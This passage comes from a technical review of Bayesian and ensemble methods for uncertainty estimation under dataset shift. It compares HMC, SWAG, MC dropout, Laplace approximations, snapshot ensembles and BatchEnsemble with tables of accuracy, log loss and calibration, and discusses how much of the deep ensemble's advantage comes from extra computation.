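| Method | Total variation from HMC | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.309 | 77.8% | 80.5% | 0.863 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.308 | 77.7% | 80.4% | 0.839 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.253 | 80.5% | 83.8% | 0.518 |
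| MC dropout | 0.232 | 79.6% | 77.7% | 0.733 |
| SWAG | 0.228 | 78.3% | 80.6% | 0.593 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.186 | 81.8% | 83.9% | 0.556 |

By total variation, SWAG and MC dropout are closer to HMC than the deep ensemble is, and Seligmann and colleagues conclude that these two methods approximate the posterior better. By agreement, however, the deep ensemble is closer than either. A likely reason for the difference is that total variation depends on confidence as well as on the predicted class. On mildly corrupted images, HMC's confidence was 6.4 points below its accuracy and SWAG's was 4.7 points below, while the deep ensemble was almost perfectly calibrated. SWAG may therefore be close to HMC partly because both are underconfident.

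Training data probably contribute to the distances too. Seligmann and colleagues' single network was nine points more accurate on ordinary images than the one Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues trained, and differences in augmentation and training-set size are the obvious explanation. If so, part of each distance would reflect the training data rather than how well a method approximates a posterior.

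A method could get a perfect score by matching HMC exactly and still predict poorly under shift. At the mildest corruption level, it would have the same log loss as HMC, 0.508, which is barely better than the single network's 0.518 and much worse than the deep ensemble's 0.305.

### Whether the chains reached the posterior

All this assumes that the HMC samples represent the true posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues compared the variation between their chains with the variation within each one. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, the resulting statistic was below 1.1, close to the ideal value of 1. The statistic was very large for some weights, so the chains had clearly not covered the same regions of weight space. The researchers considered this acceptable because only the predictions matter.

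Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) disagree. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, they conclude that even inference with impractical amounts of computation doesn't represent the posterior faithfully. Seligmann and colleagues summarise their criticism of the HMC samples as being that different chains' predictions agree too little. One chain and the combination of the other two predict the same class for 94% of ordinary images but only 86% of corrupted ones. If every chain had converged and drawn enough samples, their averaged predictions should be nearly the same for both sets of images.

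The objection casts more doubt on the reference than on the finding about robustness. If the reference is uncertain, small differences in distance from it mean little, and SWAG is only slightly closer to it than the ensemble is. But on corrupted images HMC was six points less accurate than the ensemble, and the standard deviation across its three chains was only 0.9 points. The argument about unused pixels follows directly from Bayes' rule, so it doesn't depend on sampling.

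*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives limited support to the view that extra chains add little. It ran HMC from ten random starting points and combined the results in three ways, including a plain average, but none of the combinations helped to explore different modes. This agrees with the 2021 finding that, for a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains were only slightly better than one. The 2025 paper limits its conclusion to one example, so it doesn't settle whether the ResNet-20 chains converged.

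Sharma and colleagues also question whether it is worth having a distribution over every weight. They prove that a large enough network needs only $n$ random quantities, placed before its last layer, to represent any continuous distribution over $n$ numerical outputs. Across eight datasets and four kinds of inference, including HMC, networks with only some random weights matched or beat networks in which every weight was random. The best choice of weights to randomise varied with the kind of inference. One reason the choice could matter under shift is that random weights in the first layer respond directly to whatever is new in the input, as in the unused-pixel argument.

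### Whether deep ensembles are Bayesian

Wilson and Izmailov argued in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) that ensembles are an effective way to approximate the Bayesian average, whereas Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had contrasted the two. The essay *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* also objects to presenting ensembles as a non-Bayesian competitor. The HMC results give this view some support, because the ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than were the predictions of mean-field variational inference, which is generally accepted as Bayesian.

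HMC matches the true posterior more closely than deep ensembles do, but it performs worse under corruption. The ensembles' robustness must therefore come at least partly from how they differ from the posterior under the usual Gaussian prior.

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, avoid this difficulty by giving ensembles a different prior. In empirical Bayes, the data choose the prior. One common rule picks the prior $\pi$ that makes the training data most probable on average:

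$$p_\pi(D) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \pi}\left[p(D \mid w)\right]$$

An average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it. So if any prior is allowed, the best ones put all their probability on weight settings that fit the data as well as possible. Because these settings all fit equally well, the posterior is the same as the prior.

For example, suppose that three weight settings assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 to the training data. A uniform prior over all three gives an average probability of 0.167 and a posterior of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A prior split evenly between the two best settings gives the maximum average, 0.2, and its posterior is also split evenly between them. If an ensemble consists of those two settings, averaging their predictions equally is exact Bayesian averaging under the second prior.

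The proof is sound under its assumptions, but real ensembles meet them only approximately, because training with a weight penalty or stopping early doesn't reach the best possible fit. Many statisticians would also hesitate to call a distribution a prior when it consists of a few points chosen after seeing the labels.

The theorem from Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues seems to explain less about the strong performance of ensembles than they claim. A prior with all its probability on one best-fitting setting satisfies the same conditions, so a single network also counts as exact empirical Bayes, and the theorem doesn't favour the ensemble over it. The theorem also doesn't restrict the weight of an unused pixel, because every value of that weight fits the training data equally well. Under shift, the prediction can depend on whether that weight is near zero, which in an ordinary ensemble is determined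 by the penalty and the small starting values.

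## How much of the ensemble's lead comes from extra computation

Training a ten-member ensemble takes ten times as much computation as training a single network, while most of the methods it beats need only one training run. Part of its lead may come from that extra computation, which could also be used in other ways. Training and prediction computation should be compared separately, because training happens once and prediction happens every time someone uses the system.

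### Counting in ensemble members

Ashukha and colleagues express a method's performance as a number of ensemble members. They trained 128 ordinary networks for each of four architectures on CIFAR-10 and again on CIFAR-100, and 50 on ImageNet, and measured how log loss improves as an ensemble grows. The deep ensemble equivalent of method $m$ with $k$ samples is the size of the smallest ensemble that does at least as well:

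$$\text{DEE}_m(k) = \min\left\{\, l \ge 1 \;:\; \text{CLL}_{\text{DE}}(l) \ge \text{CLL}_m(k) \,\right\}$$

CLL is the calibrated log-likelihood, measured with each method at its best temperature, and higher values are better. Fractional ensemble sizes come from linear interpolation. For example, if two networks had a log loss of 0.20 and three had 0.18, a method with a log loss of 0.19 would be equivalent to an ensemble of 2.5 networks.

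The table shows the equivalents for methods that average 100 predictions.

| Method | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Laplace, all layers | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| SWAG | 4.6 | 3.3 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 33.8 | 100 | 26.8 | 20.0 |

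A hundred dropout passes match an ensemble of at most 1.5 networks here. SWAG does much better, though on two deeper ResNets it matched only 2.0 to 3.8 networks. With only ten passes at prediction time, SWAG's figures in the table fall to between 2.5 and 4.2 networks, so an ensemble of ten networks is clearly the better use of those passes. SWAG compares more favorably on training, since it needs only one extended run to match several ordinary ones.

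Large equivalent ensemble sizes can exaggerate small differences in performance, because each added network improves the ensemble less. On ImageNet, the log loss was 0.935 for one network, 0.823 for five, 0.805 for ten and 0.788 for fifty. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) reports that the original deep-ensemble experiments found little improvement beyond ten members.

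Ashukha and colleagues measured all this on familiar data. For shifted data, we can roughly estimate the equivalent number of networks by applying the Brier score formula, $\text{Brier}_\infty + V/M$, to results already reported. In the sleep-scoring study, SWAG is worth about 2.0 networks with U-Sleep and 2.8 with the CNN-GRU. In the 2019 study, MC dropout is worth about 2.2 networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and less than one on ImageNet. The 2019 figures are medians, for which the formula is only approximate, and neither calculation adjusts temperatures. So these methods don't seem to be worth many more networks under shift than on familiar data.

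### More predictions from one training run

Snapshot ensembles, the last row of the table, collect all their members from a single training run. In each cycle, the learning rate falls from a high value to almost zero, the program saves the network, and the rate jumps back up so that the weights can move to a different basin. Each cycle lasts 40 epochs on the CIFAR datasets, so ten snapshots of VGG-16 take 400 epochs, the length of one ordinary run in this study. On CIFAR-10, these ten snapshots match 4.7 separately trained networks.

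Snapshot ensembles and two related methods reached the performance of deep ensembles with two to five times fewer training epochs on average. But they required storing many more networks, and prediction could take up to 25 times as much computation. That might be acceptable for a company that retrains often and makes few predictions, but probably not for one that runs a busy web service.

The saving also depends on the settings. On ImageNet, 50 snapshots took 2,250 epochs and matched a deep ensemble of only 4.2 networks. That is over 500 epochs per equivalent network, while an ordinary run commonly takes about 90. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that a poor learning-rate schedule is to blame. They also suspect that the score of 100 on CIFAR-10 is partly due to undertrained members in the deep ensemble used for comparison.

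Test-time augmentation needs no change to training. One network classifies several randomly cropped and flipped copies of the same image, and the program averages the results. On ImageNet, after temperature scaling, this lowered a single network's log loss from 0.938 to 0.851 with ten copies and 0.805 with fifty. A plain ten-network ensemble also reached 0.805, so fifty copies gave the same log loss with one training run instead of ten, but used five times the computation per prediction.

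With fifty augmented copies of each image, variational inference, Laplace and the single network had almost the same scores (0.805, 0.809 and 0.805). The deep ensemble kept its lead, scoring 0.739 with fifty members that each received a different copy. Augmentation helped less on CIFAR-10's small images. Ten copies lowered a Wide ResNet's log loss from 0.125 to 0.114, while ten networks reached 0.095. Augmentation may also help less with corrupted images, because every crop of a blurred photograph is blurred.

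### One larger network

The same computation could instead be used for a single, larger network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argue that such a network can match an ensemble under shift if the two perform equally well on familiar data. This challenges the usual explanation that ensembles succeed because their members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs.

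They measure the uncertainty of a distribution $p$ by $U(p) = 1 - \sum_c p(c)^2$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. An ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly:

$$U(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U(p_m) + \sum_c \mathrm{Var}_m\left[p_m(c)\right]$$

The first term of the sum is the members' average uncertainty, and the variance term measures their disagreement. For the corrupted cat picture, the members give "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.15, and the total uncertainty of 0.50 splits into 0.28 from average uncertainty and 0.22 from disagreement.

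Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's members, measured by variance, is a separate warning of unfamiliar inputs. If it is, disagreement should be higher on shifted images than on familiar ones with the same average uncertainty. They used ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Disagreement was higher on shifted images overall, but almost all of the difference vanished when they compared images with equal average uncertainty. The remaining difference was at most a few percentage points or was not statistically significant. Shift increased disagreement mainly by producing more images about which each network was already unsure, and a single network can express that kind of uncertainty.

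Zamyatin and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their deep ensemble's total entropy rose from 0.136 on CIFAR-10 to 0.593 on the most severely corrupted images and 0.829 on images of house numbers. The share due to disagreement among the ensemble's members rose only slightly, from 27% to 30% and 33%, respectively.

Abe and colleagues then asked whether ensembles lose less performance than single networks under dataset shift. They collected 137 CIFAR-10 networks with 32 architectures and 78 ImageNet networks, and plotted each network's error on familiar data against its error on shifted data. The single networks fell close to a straight line, so familiar error predicts shifted error fairly well. Ensembles of four fell on almost the same line, with coefficients that differed by 1% at most. Ensembles also had no visible advantage in log loss or Brier score. The same was true of mixed-architecture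 ensembles and MC dropout.

An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and one wider ResNet had the same Brier score on CIFAR-10 (0.084) and on a newly collected version of its test set (0.210). Their improvements over a single ResNet-18 on each image were also correlated, at 0.81 on the original set and 0.76 on the new one. Some correlation is automatic because both improvements are measured against the same baseline score. But the improvements were about as similar as one would expect from two ensembles of equal quality, so the wider network doesn't seem to gain in a different way.

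The networks in this argument are matched on performance, not computation. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network as good as an ensemble isn't always easy, and they still consider ensembling a reliable way to improve a model. In the 2019 comparison, doubling a network's width brought no improvement under corruption, so extra size evidently doesn't guarantee the performance the argument assumes.

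The evidence on calibration is also weaker than the evidence on accuracy. A single network's ECE on familiar data barely predicted its ECE under shift, so Abe and colleagues had no trend line to compare the ensembles against. They instead used a calibration error based on squared gaps, which gave a clear line for CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet networks split into two groups by architecture. Yet the 2019 ensembles had their most striking lead in ECE on the harder corruptions.

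### Cases off the line

Some experiments outside image classification contradict the general claim. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict California house prices. They moved rows with extreme values of two influential features from the training data to the test set, where these rows make up about half the total. Before the shift, a single network and a ten-member ensemble both had a typical error of about 0.10, with prices scaled from 0 to 1. Under shift, the single network's error rose to 0.54, while the ensemble's rose only to 0.18.

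Averaging would produce about this gap if nearly all of the single network's error varied randomly between training runs, since $0.54/\sqrt{10} = 0.17$. A network that predicts a number can be wrong by any amount outside the range of its training data, and averaging cancels errors in opposite directions. Class probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far members can diverge and may be why Abe and colleagues saw no such effect on images. Disagreement among members was also a distinct signal here, supplying less than a tenth of the ensemble's predicted variance on familiar rows and more than nine tenths under shift. On a second regression dataset, about diabetes, the same kind of shift had almost no effect on any method.

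The sleep-scoring results are another possible exception. Single SWA networks matched the deep ensembles on familiar recordings but did worse on the shifted cohorts, though results vary too much between U-Sleep runs for this to be conclusive. Disagreement among the *Shifts* weather models was a good sign of a new climate, but this is not a counterexample because those models were boosted decision trees, and Abe and colleagues restrict their conclusions to neural networks.

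The case for attributing the ensemble's lead to extra computation is fairly strong for image classifiers under moderate shifts. If one large image network and an ensemble score equally on familiar data, there is little reason to expect the ensemble to hold up better under these shifts. For numerical predictions outside the training range, the Californian result is a good reason to keep the ensemble.

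### Bayesian members

Abe and colleagues also tested an exact Bayesian model on a synthetic regression problem. Among inputs with equal noise, it was more uncertain about unfamiliar ones, whereas their ensembles were not. They conclude that ensemble members are not true samples from a posterior. Giving each member its own distribution, as Wilson and Izmailov did in 2020 with MultiSWAG, might fix this, but the evidence under shift is mixed. On moderately corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Seligmann and colleagues found MultiSWAG as accurate as a deep ensemble but slightly worse on log loss, and in sleep scoring it had no consistent lead.

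Jordahn and colleagues ran the most systematic test of how the benefit changes with ensemble size. They trained each model 30 times on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of film-review sentences and a set of molecules, then formed random ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members. The table gives each method's average rank on log loss for familiar data, where 1 is best and 5 is worst. The last column shows the Laplace approximation refined with a normalizing flow, a learned transformation that can turn a Gaussian into a distribution with a different shape.

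| Members | Plain networks | SWA | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace | Laplace with flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

SWAG is clearly best as a single model, but plain ensembles are slightly better with ten or more members. With 20 members on CIFAR-10, log loss was 0.139 for plain Wide ResNet 16-4 networks and 0.143 for SWAG.

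However, ensembles with the same number of members differ in how much training they need. The Wide ResNet 16-4 trains for up to 100 epochs, and SWAG adds another 100 to collect its snapshots, so one SWAG member takes about as much training as two plain ones. The next table compares log loss at roughly equal training.

| Training epochs | Ensembles compared | CIFAR-10: plain | CIFAR-10: SWAG | CIFAR-100: plain | CIFAR-100: SWAG |
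|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 plain, 1 SWAG | 0.175 | 0.180 | 0.885 | 0.960 |
| 1,000 | 10 plain, 5 SWAG | 0.143 | 0.149 | 0.770 | 0.802 |
| 2,000 | 20 plain, 10 SWAG | 0.139 | 0.145 | 0.755 | 0.782 |

The plain ensembles perform better than SWAG in every row, even the one where SWAG has a single member. SWAG uses 200 passes per prediction in this study, while the plain ensembles use between 2 and 20.

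With the larger Wide ResNet 28-10, the result is the opposite for small budgets. SWAG adds only 25 epochs to the network's usual 200, and one SWAG model had a log loss of 0.146 on CIFAR-10, better than the 0.161 of two plain networks with nearly twice the training. These training figures exclude the search for SWAG's learning rate, in which Jordahn and colleagues tried 21 values for every network. At 25 epochs per value, the search took 525 epochs per network, more than the 400 needed to train two extra networks.

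They looked for technical reasons why Bayesian members stop helping. Drawing more than 200 samples made no difference. Weighting the members by their performance on validation data didn't help, because the best weights were almost equal. They also shrank the members' distributions by multiplying every covariance matrix by a factor between 0.001 and 1, and in nearly all cases some shrinking improved log loss on familiar data. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate amount of shrinking beat both the unshrunk distributions and the plain ensemble, most clearly with five or ten members.

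Jordahn and colleagues tuned each model separately, which tends to leave the ensemble underconfident. On CIFAR-100, the ECE of last-layer Laplace rose from 0.025 for one model to 0.082 for an ensemble of twenty, while that of plain networks fell from 0.066 to 0.049. This suggests that the spread suited to a single model is too wide for a member of an ensemble. The experiment didn't include temperature scaling, so a single temperature constant might remove part of the plain ensembles' advantage.

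Bayesian members kept a small lead in detecting unfamiliar data, such as house numbers given to a CIFAR-10 network, even at 10 and 20 members. The best method varied between datasets. On molecules, ensembles of SWA networks, which have no distribution around each solution, did better than SWAG ensembles. The study didn't test corrupted images, so it can't show whether the crossover at ten members also occurs under covariate shift. Its advice is to add plain members where memory allows, and to consider last-layer Laplace where there is only enough memory for a few members.

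### BatchEnsemble

BatchEnsemble tries to save on the members themselves by making them share most of their weights. Each layer has one full weight matrix $W$, and member $i$ has two short vectors, $r_i$ and $s_i$, that rescale its rows and columns:

$$W_i = W \odot \left(r_i s_i^{\top}\right)$$

A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. Ten independent members would need 2.6 million, while BatchEnsemble needs only about 272,000. The program can rescale the layer's input by $s_i$, apply the shared $W$ and rescale the output by $r_i$, without building ten separate matrices. All members can therefore run together in one batch, but the batch contains a copy of the input for each member, so the method saves much more memory than arithmetic.

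Two papers from January 2026 reach opposite conclusions about how much of the ensemble's lead comes from extra computation. Zamyatin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs with five random seeds. The table shows their results at the most severe corruption level and their AUROC for detecting house numbers.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Log loss, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | AUROC, house numbers |
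|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 55.8% | 2.55 | 0.323 | 0.893 |
| MC dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 2.05 | 0.251 | 0.884 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 2.36 | 0.308 | 0.888 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 1.68 | 0.206 | 0.924 |

BatchEnsemble is close to the single network in every column. Its members hardly disagreed, with a mutual information of 0.008 on corrupted images, compared with 0.176 for the deep ensemble. In a further test on MNIST with a simple fully connected network, BatchEnsemble's four members had almost identical weights and predictions.

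Blørstad and colleagues tested ten-member ensembles on five tabular datasets and two time series, also with five seeds. On the shifted California house prices, BatchEnsemble's error matched the deep ensemble's 0.18, far below the single network's 0.54, so BatchEnsemble did not behave like a single network there. On the census income data, it had the best accuracy and log loss both before and after the shift. It also had the lowest prediction error on both time series. For the income task, it used 7,584 parameters, compared with 46,100 for the deep ensemble.

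Part of the conflict comes from easier tests. On several of the tables, a single network did as well as any ensemble, so matching a deep ensemble there proves little. Easier tests can't explain the Californian result. Blørstad and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks, which reuse the same filters across an image, make it hard for ensemble members to differ from one another. They acknowledge that this doesn't account for the fully connected network on MNIST.

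Layer size may be a better explanation. The tabular networks have hidden layers of only 32 units. A layer from 32 units to 32 has 1,024 shared weights, and the ten members' separate vectors, including bias terms, add 960 more. In the largest layers of a ResNet-18, ten members' scaling vectors would amount to less than half a percent of the shared weights. An MNIST network reads 784 pixels, so its members probably also have few separate weights relative to the shared ones. Blørstad and colleagues found that a ten-layer network did significantly worse when fewer than eight layers had separate vectors, which fits the idea that members need enough separate weights. Neither paper tested this directly by varying layer width on a fixed dataset.

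Training length could matter too. The tabular networks trained for 500 epochs. Zamyatin and colleagues note that the paper that introduced BatchEnsemble trained larger image networks for 250 epochs or more, and they attribute much of its better result to that scale. They recommend reporting disagreement between ensemble members along with the usual scores. Measuring it requires no labels, so a team can run BatchEnsemble on its own unfamiliar inputs and check whether the members differ at all before relying on their average.
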